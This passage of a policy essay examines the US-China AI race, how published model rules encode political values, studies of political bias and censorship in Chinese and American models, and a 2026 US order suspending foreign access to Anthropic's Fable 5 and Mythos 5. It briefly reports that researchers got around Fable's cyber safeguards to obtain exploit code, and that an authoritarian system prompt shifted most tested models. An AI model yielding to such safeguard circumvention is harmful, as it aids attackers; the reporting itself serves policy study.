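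The games are weak evidence about China. Most players came from the United States and Europe and were less comfortable playing Chinese roles, so the responsible Chinese government in these games may reflect what Western players hoped for. The facilitators also helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they had filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 games. The facilitators' willingness to accept a Chinese victory depends mostly on a guarantee of independence, and they admitted that it would be very hard to stop a winner from breaking it.

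RAND ran a different set of exercises about AGI, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would have an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. If a race for a democratic lead requires bypassing those procedures, it weakens some of the checks that are supposed to make American leadership democratic.

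### Speed, fear and resilience

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, includes opposing views on whether speed itself is dangerous. Sarah Kreps thought the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when each government has to guess what the other has. She noted that similar uncertainty led to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. A faster race would shorten this period, and AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react. But she assumed that governments could see roughly how far their rivals had got, which racing governments have reason to hide. She also expected AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so a race she considered fast might still be much slower than the one Amodei has in mind.

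Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thought competition was already making companies careless. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He also pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all have safety policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. This is direct evidence of corner-cutting, but it concerns competition between companies, which an agreement between the United States and China would not by itself remove.

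James Fearon, a political scientist, doubted that anyone could win as completely as Amodei fears. Even a country with AGI couldn't rely on destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons in one strike, or on shooting down every missile, because it couldn't rehearse the attack and the rival could use decoys. If he is right, a Chinese lead in AI would not let China safely invade the United States, and the case for racing is much weaker. But nuclear weapons don't protect people from their own government. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, warned that a government might still attack first if it wrongly believed its nuclear weapons were about to become useless.

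Eric Schmidt and two co-authors proposed that great powers threaten to sabotage each other's attempts to build superintelligence alone, to deter them from trying. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects such threats between great powers and recommends restraint, reassurance and resilience instead.

Frelinger and Mueller developed the idea of resilience in their "Rideout" strategy of April 2026. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its rivals' AI-enabled weapons, so that it could ride out whatever happened and keep its options open. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down. They took inspiration from what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Missile submarines, for example, allowed each side to survive a first strike, so neither had to rush into one.

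If the strategy worked, it would reduce the risk of conquest without increasing the risk of loss of control, and it would make coming second less frightening. But it wouldn't slow AI down, so it offers little protection if Tegmark is right that the winner won't control what it builds. Amodei also expects defences to need AI about as powerful as the attacker's, in which case a resilient country would still have to keep up.

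### Dropping the rules to go faster

Some politicians want to win the race by removing safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argued that they rely on three false promises. The first is a lasting lead, but he reported that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two in 13 months. The second is faster innovation, but companies say that clear rules can speed up their work by reducing uncertainty. The third is security, but abandoning oversight would make it easier for rivals and terrorists to get dangerous capabilities.

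Abiri's point about the lead is his strongest, because it would be foolish to give up permanent protections for an advantage that lasts a few months. However, a gap in test scores doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chips. His claim that environmental standards helped to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD is less convincing as an argument about innovation, because those rules rewarded companies for building a particular product. A rule that requires six months of testing delays the company by six months, which matters if the lead is only that long. Abiri's argument is stronger against politicians such as Ted Cruz than against Amodei, who wants both a lead and mandatory tests.

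### Amodei's call to slow down

By September 2026, Amodei had moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for the leading companies to slow down together. It was one of several such calls that year, including the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Taken literally, his call contradicts his 2024 advice to scale quickly, but it fits the purpose of that advice if scaling was only a way to gain a lead, since he had already proposed in January that democracies could use a lead to make AI safer.

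If distillation keeps Chinese models only a few months behind, as Amodei thinks, a six-month pause might use up the whole American lead. It could use up less, because copying works only while there are better models to copy. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies that relied on copying them would have to slow down too, or do the research themselves with fewer chips. They would probably catch up eventually, so a pause that China hasn't joined can provide only limited time.

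Tegmark would still object that Amodei wants to reach the same goal more slowly. Under Tegmark's plan, no developer could build AGI without first giving regulators a quantitative guarantee of its safety, however long that took.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human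 judgment firmly in command".

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi said the countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This goes further than a 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the agreement's value depends on what counts as a major action, and on whether either government could check what the other's weapons were doing.

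None of this is an agreement to slow down. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The day after the meeting, Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (SI is his preferred abbreviation for AI). Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, who thought the United States wanted to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. By late November the two governments had announced talks, exchanges of testing methods and a warning system, but no limit on how fast either would develop AI. The leaders expected to meet again in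 December at the G20 summit in Miami.

A promise of human control also doesn't specify which humans will have it. A dictator who commands an army of drones is a human in control, so Xi can make the promise without loosening his party's hold on China. The talks therefore address Tegmark's main fear but not Amodei's. An agreement may require leaving Amodei's out, since the facilitators of Intelligence Rising found that rivals needed to know that the winner would leave their governments alone. But a democratic government that signed such a guarantee would have to give up Amodei's 2024 hope of using AI to help Chinese dissidents change their government.

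## What models do when given democratic or national values

People who want AI models to behave democratically assume that a developer can turn democratic values into instructions. Many advocates of a coalition of democracies also assume that models from democracies behave differently from Chinese ones. Anyone can examine the first assumption by reading the rules that American companies and the Chinese government have published. Researchers have tested the second, mostly by asking models about political leaders, authority and China.

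### Two companies' rules and one government's

In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to "assume an objective point of view" and to "present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. It also told them not to help with targeted manipulation of political views. The objectivity rule ranked low enough that a user or a company deploying the model could override it, for example to build a debating coach that argues one side. OpenAI wants its models to describe both sides of an argument about taxes but to say plainly that slavery was wrong. It is less clear how they should treat a question about dictatorship. Later in 2025 OpenAI added principles that protect parts of democracy even if the model never expresses an opinion about it. They are meant to hold for every customer and, among other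 things, forbid using the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode people's participation in civic life.

That October, OpenAI published a test of whether ChatGPT was politically biased. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* pointed out that the company never defined bias. The test measured whether ChatGPT expressed political opinions as its own, amplified users' emotional language or covered only one side of a contested topic. A model could do well on all of these and still leave out a fact that embarrassed both main parties.

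In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to behave rather like a civil servant on contested political questions, giving balanced information and keeping its own opinions to itself, without pretending the evidence is even when it isn't. But Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should ask whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether they can still be held to account, and whether they are acting openly. An American president who cancelled an election would fail this test, and so would a Chinese general who staged a coup.

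Critics have mostly objected to Anthropic's role rather than to the values. Belshaw thought the document was good enough to make people complacent about who should write such rules. A Lawfare article argued that a constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic's document doesn't set out to do. Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, found it unclear how Anthropic builds the constitution into Claude's training and where the company's more specific guidelines come from.

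Since August 2023, Chinese law has required companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China to uphold the "core socialist values". Their services may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same provision also bans terrorism, ethnic hatred and pornography, which most democracies restrict as well. Companies that offer a model only to users abroad don't have to comply.

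A February 2024 technical standard, which became the basis of a national standard in November 2025, turned these duties into tests. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and has to show that at least 90% of the answers in a sample are acceptable. It also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and at most 5% of the second. A developer therefore can't comply by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether, because the chatbot has to give acceptable answers about the Chinese system.

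China's core socialist values include democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law, so its list of values is close to the OECD's. The differences appear only in the instructions about particular answers. None of the three sets of rules came from a public decision, although Anthropic and OpenAI have made small changes after consulting people.

### Three requests

Developers could write these commitments more sharply than any of the real documents do. One possible specification is neutral between forms of government. Another commits the model to democratic procedure, meaning that it protects people's ability to criticise, organise against and replace their rulers. A third makes the model loyal to one state. The Model Spec is closest to neutrality, Claude's constitution to democratic procedure and the Chinese rules to loyalty. A model that followed each specification strictly might respond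 to three requests like this:

| Request | Neutral | Democratic procedure | Loyal to one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official wants help drafting censorship rules | Drafts them, like any other law | Drafts narrow rules that courts can review, but no ban on criticising the government | Drafts them if the official works for its state |
| A citizen asks whether monarchy is better than democracy | Gives the arguments and no verdict | Gives the arguments, including any that her government suppresses | Defends its own state's system |
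| A democracy's security agency wants profiles of protesters | Treats the request like one from any other government | Refuses, unless the agency has evidence of a crime and a judge's approval | Helps if the agency belongs to its state |

"Censorship rules" could mean a German regulation against Nazi propaganda or a ban on calling the president corrupt. Unlike the neutral model, the model committed to democratic procedure has a reason to treat these differently, because the second would stop voters from learning why they might want a new president. It could readily help an election commission ban false claims about the date of a vote. A ban on false claims about candidates is a harder case, because the United States and the European Union disagree about rules of this kind, and a commitment to democracy alone doesn't settle the matter.

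The specifications differ least on the question about monarchy. A model committed to democratic procedure doesn't have to say that democracy is better, since Sen's case for free discussion leaves that conclusion to the citizen. It might point out that Norway and Japan have both a monarch and free elections, and that the user may really be asking whether people should be able to vote their rulers out. A neutral model could say all of this too. Their answers would differ if she lived in Thailand, where insulting the king can bring up to 15 years in prison for each offence. A model that was neutral in the sense of deferring to each country's law might decline to discuss the king's faults, while one committed to democratic procedure would discuss them and warn her about the risk. A loyal model would defend its own country's system, so a Saudi one would defend monarchy and an American one would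 defend a republic.

A request to profile protesters is the best test of whether a model follows democratic principles or merely sides with a democracy. A model loyal to the United States would compile a list of protesters in Chicago for an American agency but refuse to compile one in Shanghai for a Chinese agency. A model committed to democratic procedure would refuse both. A neutral model would have to help both agencies or neither, and it couldn't decide by checking whether each request was lawful, since a dictator writes his own laws. An elected government could argue that its agency is accountable to courts and might be trying to prevent a riot. That is a reason to help with a warrant against a man who has thrown a petrol bomb, but it doesn't justify a file on everyone who marched with him.

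Even a well-written rule may not apply to the model a government agency uses. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that Claude's constitution, including its comparison to a soldier, does not govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplies to the American military. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded the use of Claude for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused. If the article is right, the company's negotiating position protected people in that case, and Claude's published values had little to do with it.

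### Whether nationality shows

In 2023, Anthropic researchers built GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from international surveys, to compare models with public opinion. Their model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Europe and some South American countries. They tested only this American model, which is long obsolete, so they couldn't compare developers from different countries.

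Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, made that comparison with 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden," in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. In a new conversation, they showed the same model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. They used this method because models give unstable answers when asked directly for their political opinions.

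The answers varied with the language and the developer's region. The sharpest contrast was between Chinese models writing in Chinese and American models writing in English. The American models were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's model was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmental causes than the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Baidu's model was more supportive of Chinese policy than the model from Alibaba, another Chinese company. Buyl and colleagues suggested that Baidu was targeting the domestic market while Alibaba wanted customers abroad.

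These results are good evidence that a model's origin matters, with some reservations. The researchers measured how favourable each group was relative to the others, so a low score doesn't mean that a model condemned someone. Each model also rated its own descriptions, so a Chinese model that treats praise of Mao as ordinary may rate a flattering description as neutral, which would make the differences look smaller than they are. The comparison of Chinese models in Chinese with American models in English intentionally combines the effects of origin and language. The researchers did not call any model biased, because they doubted that a neutral standard exists. They argued that governments should prevent monopolies and make developers disclose their design choices, and that rules requiring neutrality would be open to political abuse.

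Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, tested eight models for democratic or authoritarian leanings in English and Mandarin. They first used the F-scale, a 1950 questionnaire that measures authoritarian attitudes. Each model rated its agreement, from 1 to 6, with 30 statements such as "Obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn." In English, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 1.89 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.03, which indicates strong disagreement with the statements. Every model scored higher in Mandarin, but the difference was statistically significant for only half of them. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 3.86 in Mandarin, slightly above the midpoint of 3.5.

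They then asked the models 39 questions, adapted from opinion polls, about the leader of each of 197 countries, such as whether the model approved of how the leader handled the economy. They converted the answers to a score from −1 (unfavourable) to +1 (favourable) and measured each model's preference for democratic leaders by subtracting the average score for authoritarian leaders from the average for democratic ones. The table leaves out Claude and xAI's Grok, which refused too often for their scores to mean much.

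| Model | Country | Preference for democratic leaders, English | Preference for democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | United States | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek V3 | China | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | China | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Ministral-8B | France | 0.19 | 0.04 |

In English, the two Chinese models preferred democratic leaders slightly more than the three American ones did. In Mandarin, the French model preferred them least. All of these preferences are small; GPT-4o's in English was less than a quarter of a point on the original four-point scale. The questions were also about how leaders perform, and someone can think an autocrat manages the economy well without wanting to live under him.

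A model can strongly favor one leader without much effect on its average across 197, which helps reconcile these results with those of Buyl and colleagues. A Chinese model could treat the rulers of Chad or Belarus much as an American model does and still defend Xi Jinping. A developer that wants to satisfy Beijing does not need to make its model admire dictators in general.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked models "Who is a {nationality} role model?" for 222 nationalities. About 38% of the people the models named in English were political figures, and another AI model classified about 36% of those figures as authoritarian. In Mandarin the shares were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad. The models may have taken "role model" to mean a famous leader, since they named fewer authoritarian figures, though still some, when given a definition that stressed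 good conduct. A child using a chatbot for homework might accept such a list without question.

### From questionnaires to ordinary requests

Few users make a model choose a number, as the F-scale does. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, Europe, Russia and the United States, partly to see whether answers to such questionnaires predict anything. It used questions from 15 surveys of authoritarian attitudes, invented situations in which the model had to choose an action, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks on political subjects, such as a policy statement about Saudi Arabia's politics. All 17 models agreed with authoritarian statements fairly often in the surveys but endorsed authoritarian views far less often in the writing tasks. Two of the Russian models endorsed such views in only about 1% and 2% of their answers to those tasks.

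A separate AI model judged the realistic answers, and its errors can greatly distort the measured rate when authoritarian answers are rare. Suppose the judge catches 80% of authoritarian answers, wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 8% of all answers. The true share is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or 4%, half the flagged share. Einwiller and colleagues corrected their figures this way after checking the judge against human-labelled answers.

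The models that gave authoritarian answers most often came from the United States, the European Union and Russia, and Einwiller and colleagues concluded that a model's origin did not predict how authoritarian it was. DeepSeek V3.2 endorsed authoritarian statements in about 17% of its open-ended survey answers, compared with about 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 52% for Grok 4.1 Fast, although the margins of error were wide. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a Polish journal article, by contrast links models' political leanings to the political culture of their home countries. The findings may differ partly because Einwiller and colleagues used only English prompts, which would hide any difference that appears when a user writes in Chinese or Russian. Their definition of authoritarianism also includes strong commitment to traditional norms, which a devout voter may have while fully supporting democracy.

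Models from democracies aren't neutral between political parties either. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with parties' actual votes, and found that leading models were centrist or left-leaning and consistently negative about right-wing conservative parties. This gives some support to the complaint behind Donald Trump's order on "woke AI". It doesn't show that the models are undemocratic, since a newspaper can favour one party and still accept the result when another wins.

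### The language of the question

The language of the prompt seems to account for much of the difference between models. According to Osmonbekov (2026), a study in *Nature* found evidence that material from Chinese state-controlled media gets into training data and influences how models answer questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. *Model Audit*, a 2026 comparison that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, found the same pattern in every commercial model it covered. For each question, a judge compared a model's Chinese and English answers and picked the one that reflected better on the Chinese leader or institution concerned. This shows which language produced the more favourable answers but not how much more favourable they were, because the answer picked could still be severely critical.

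The effect probably comes from training data, and doesn't require anyone to interfere with an American company. China's censors remove critical writing and state media publish a great deal, which shapes the Chinese text that developers collect from the internet. Translation may also contribute, since a statement about honour or obedience may sound milder in Mandarin. If training data is the main cause, keeping frontier models in democratic hands does little for a reader in Taipei or Kuala Lumpur who asks an American chatbot about Xi in Chinese. A developer could correct this by adding more writing by Chinese exiles and people in Taiwan, but it would have to decide what mixture was fair.

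NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested how often chatbots repeated false claims promoted by Beijing. On average, they did so 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. DeepSeek had the worst combined result, at 50% in Mandarin and 30% in English, though the chatbot from the French company Mistral did almost as badly. ChatGPT had the best result, 13%, but it and Google's Gemini did worse in English than in Mandarin.

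### An evaluator with a side

The most influential test of Chinese models came from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic in September 2025. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The underlying rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party's line in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models. The test had 190 questions, according to iHLS, so the gap in English would be only about five or six answers if each question counted once. CAISI called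 its results preliminary.

In NIST's later *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, followed about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had added questions since it evaluated DeepSeek, so the two models' figures can't be compared. When CAISI evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, it published results on capability and cost but none on censorship.

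CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China in AI. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that American AI "dominates". This is a reason to check the evaluation's design, though not to dismiss its results, which point the same way as several other studies. CAISI's questions on censorship covered only Beijing's narratives. A test written in Beijing might check whether American models repeat misleading claims by the US government, for example about weapons in Iraq in 2003, and Chinese models might do better on it. A fairer test would put both sets of questions to every model.

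Other evaluators have used scoring that favors one side of a political dispute. In *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit* (Lin and Sadeghi, 2025), the five leading Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time. The claims NewsGuard counted as false included "Taiwan is a part of China" and the claim that there is no Taiwanese president. The second is false, since Taiwan's voters elect a president. The first is a claim about sovereignty on which governments disagree, and the United States takes no formal position on it. A chatbot would be one-sided if it presented either answer to that question as settled.

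AI judges can introduce the same problem. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared that model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, to do the scoring, and people checked only part of its work. Einwiller and colleagues were more careful with their survey answers, counting one as authoritarian only if American, Chinese and Middle Eastern models all agreed. This rule limits the effect of a judge biased against a model, but a single lenient judge can keep an authoritarian answer from being counted.

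### Censorship and a point of view

Expressing a political opinion is different from censorship, and evaluators who combine the two in one score make it hard to tell which a model is doing. A model that argues that China's political system has reduced poverty better than India's is expressing an opinion, and readers can look up the figures and disagree. A model that denies there is evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, is censoring, because it keeps readers from knowing there is anything to argue about. The same distinction applies to American models. Saying that dictatorship is wrong is an opinion, but it would be censorship if a model left out the CIA's part in the 1953 coup in Iran.

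Censorship by omission can be harder to notice than a refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a test of DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen with over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often, but clearly. Ernie and Qwen wrote longer answers that were sometimes completely misleading. The answers were almost the same in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, which conflicts with CAISI's finding that Kimi was much less censored outside Chinese. The two tests used different models, and a company's own chatbot may have filters that are absent when someone runs the model separately. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) attributed DeepSeek's censorship to Chinese law. The standard requires both refusals and acceptable answers about politics, which would explain why testers find both.

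The origin of Chinese models would matter much less if outsiders could easily remove their censorship, at least to users who can choose which version they run. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove what the Chinese government calls guidance of public opinion, which shapes content as well as blocking it. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a more hopeful result from CTGT, an American company that trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. CTGT compared the two models on 152 pairs of prompts, each with one question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. DeepSeek denied that there was evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new model said that the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

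Both findings may be right, because training a new model on another model's answers passes on only what those answers contain, while a developer who adapts the Chinese model itself starts with all of its parameters. CTGT tested a single pair of models, used AI judges from four American companies and couldn't say why the censorship had disappeared. Its result is a reason to doubt that Chinese influence always spreads, but only weak evidence that it never does.

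Users can also remove a model's safeguards, whichever country the model comes from. When Einwiller and colleagues added a simple authoritarian system prompt, 15 of their 17 models promoted more authoritarian views. An interior ministry that rents an American model could quickly try the same thing. The developer might notice and cut the ministry off if it monitors its customers and is willing to lose the contract. It could not stop a ministry that had downloaded an open-weight model.

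## Who is in the coalition and who controls access

A developer can cut off a customer who misuses its model, and the developer's government can order it to cut off a whole country. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including British and Japanese users, from Anthropic's two newest models. Until then, the debate about a coalition of democracies had mostly concerned what its members would do to China, but the ban showed that the strongest member could also cut off the others' access.

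### The conditions for joining

By November 2026, companies and governments had put forward at least five sets of conditions for sharing in advanced AI:

- OpenAI's tiers of March 2025 asked a country to sign up to democratic AI principles and keep American chips away from China.
- Dario Amodei's essay of June 2026 asked members to renounce AI repression and accept safeguards against it.
- Chris Lehane of OpenAI described a US-led forum "for the different democratic countries" that month, in Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Countries that helped to create its safety standards would have a path to continued access to frontier models.
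- G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, in which officials would vet each partner to make sure it posed no threat to national security, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026).
- Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November, promising to protect sensitive AI technology from theft and smuggling and to secure the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on.

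Only Lehane limited membership to democracies, and he didn't say who would judge which countries qualified. The two schemes governments worked on are about security.

The San Francisco Declaration came out of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain pact. When the pact began in December 2025, the State Department said it aimed to reduce "coercive dependencies" and not to isolate any one country, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Those aims did not include a promise to admit only democracies, so American officials haven't broken one. But Pax Silica is the nearest thing to the coalition that Altman and Amodei proposed, so its membership is good evidence of whom Washington would choose.

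### Who got in

The table compares countries using Freedom House's scores from its 2025 edition, which covers 2024, and the V-Dem Institute's categories from 2026. Freedom House, a Washington group that the US government has long helped to fund, scores political rights and civil liberties out of 100. V-Dem, based in Sweden, sorts countries by type of government. It calls a country an electoral autocracy if its multiparty elections aren't free and fair, and a closed autocracy if it holds no multiparty elections for its national leadership.

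| Signatory | Freedom House score | V-Dem category |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 96 | Democracy |
| Australia | 95 | Democracy |
| United Kingdom | 92 | Democracy |
| United States | 84 | Democracy |
| South Korea | 81 | Democracy |
| Israel | 73 | Democracy |
| India | 63 | Electoral autocracy |
| Singapore | 48 | Electoral autocracy |
| Qatar | 25 | Closed autocracy |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | Closed autocracy |

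India's rating is open to argument. V-Dem relies on expert judgement, the Indian government rejects the rating, and Indian voters took away the ruling party's majority in 2024, which they couldn't have done if elections were a formality. Nobody disputes the ratings of the two countries at the bottom. V-Dem's 2026 report, which covers the first year of Donald Trump's second term, puts the United States below its highest category, liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. A coalition that admitted only countries in that category would exclude the United States, its own leader.

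Several democracies weren't among the first signatories, including France, Canada, Brazil and even Taiwan, the home of TSMC. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, the State Department official in charge, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. Being a US ally predicts who signed better than being a democracy does, but not perfectly, since India has no defence treaty with the United States. What each country can supply may explain more of the list. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium, which chipmakers use for cooling, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has money and cheap energy.

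The UAE's case shows what membership involves. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the US and UAE governments announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI then agreed with the Emirati company G42 and several American partners to build Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster, on the campus. The UAE promised to match its domestic spending with investment in American infrastructure. That November, the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to about 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that the UAE joined Pax Silica early in 2026 and that its joint working group on AI with the United States first met in April.

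None of these conditions concerned how the UAE treats its government's critics. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights activist, to ten years in prison over his online posts. Two years earlier, researchers had found that someone had tried to install Israeli spyware on his phone. Under Amodei's conditions, the UAE would have to give up AI surveillance of people like Mansoor before joining the coalition. OpenAI could refuse to let the police use its models, but the government owns the land and the power supply, so it is in a good position to object.

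The rest of American policy follows the same pattern. Joe Biden's diffusion rule gave 18 close allies almost free access to chips but put Poland, India and Brazil in the same middle tier as Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to support exports of complete packages of American chips, models and applications. Companies that want the department's help must name the countries they will sell to and obey export controls, but those countries don't have to be democracies.

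Trump has also allowed chip sales to China, the country the coalition was supposed to exclude. In December 2025 he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chip, so selling it didn't give away the whole American lead, but Amodei had wanted to withhold such chips. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, thought it absurd for the same administration to export advanced chips to China and ban Britain from the best American models.

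### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic sold it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that would use it to find and repair software flaws. Organisations in more than 15 countries had received earlier access to Mythos, including some that ran power, water and health services, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

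Three days after the release, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent and fair process for using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

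Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order kept a British hospital from using Fable and did not keep the capability from anyone, since the hospital's attackers could use Kimi.

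Some people saw the order as punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Claude. But the government soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners too, which suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general. Kahn quoted the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition in every press release.

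David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and the government would lift the control as soon as possible, according to InfoQ (2026). Over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said it blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations that had relied on Mythos were still waiting for access.

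Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set the terms in a letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity to it. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Lutnick also wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026). He probably meant the security changes, but read literally, he was naming the United States as the alignment target of a product that Anthropic sells worldwide.

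### Lunch at Évian

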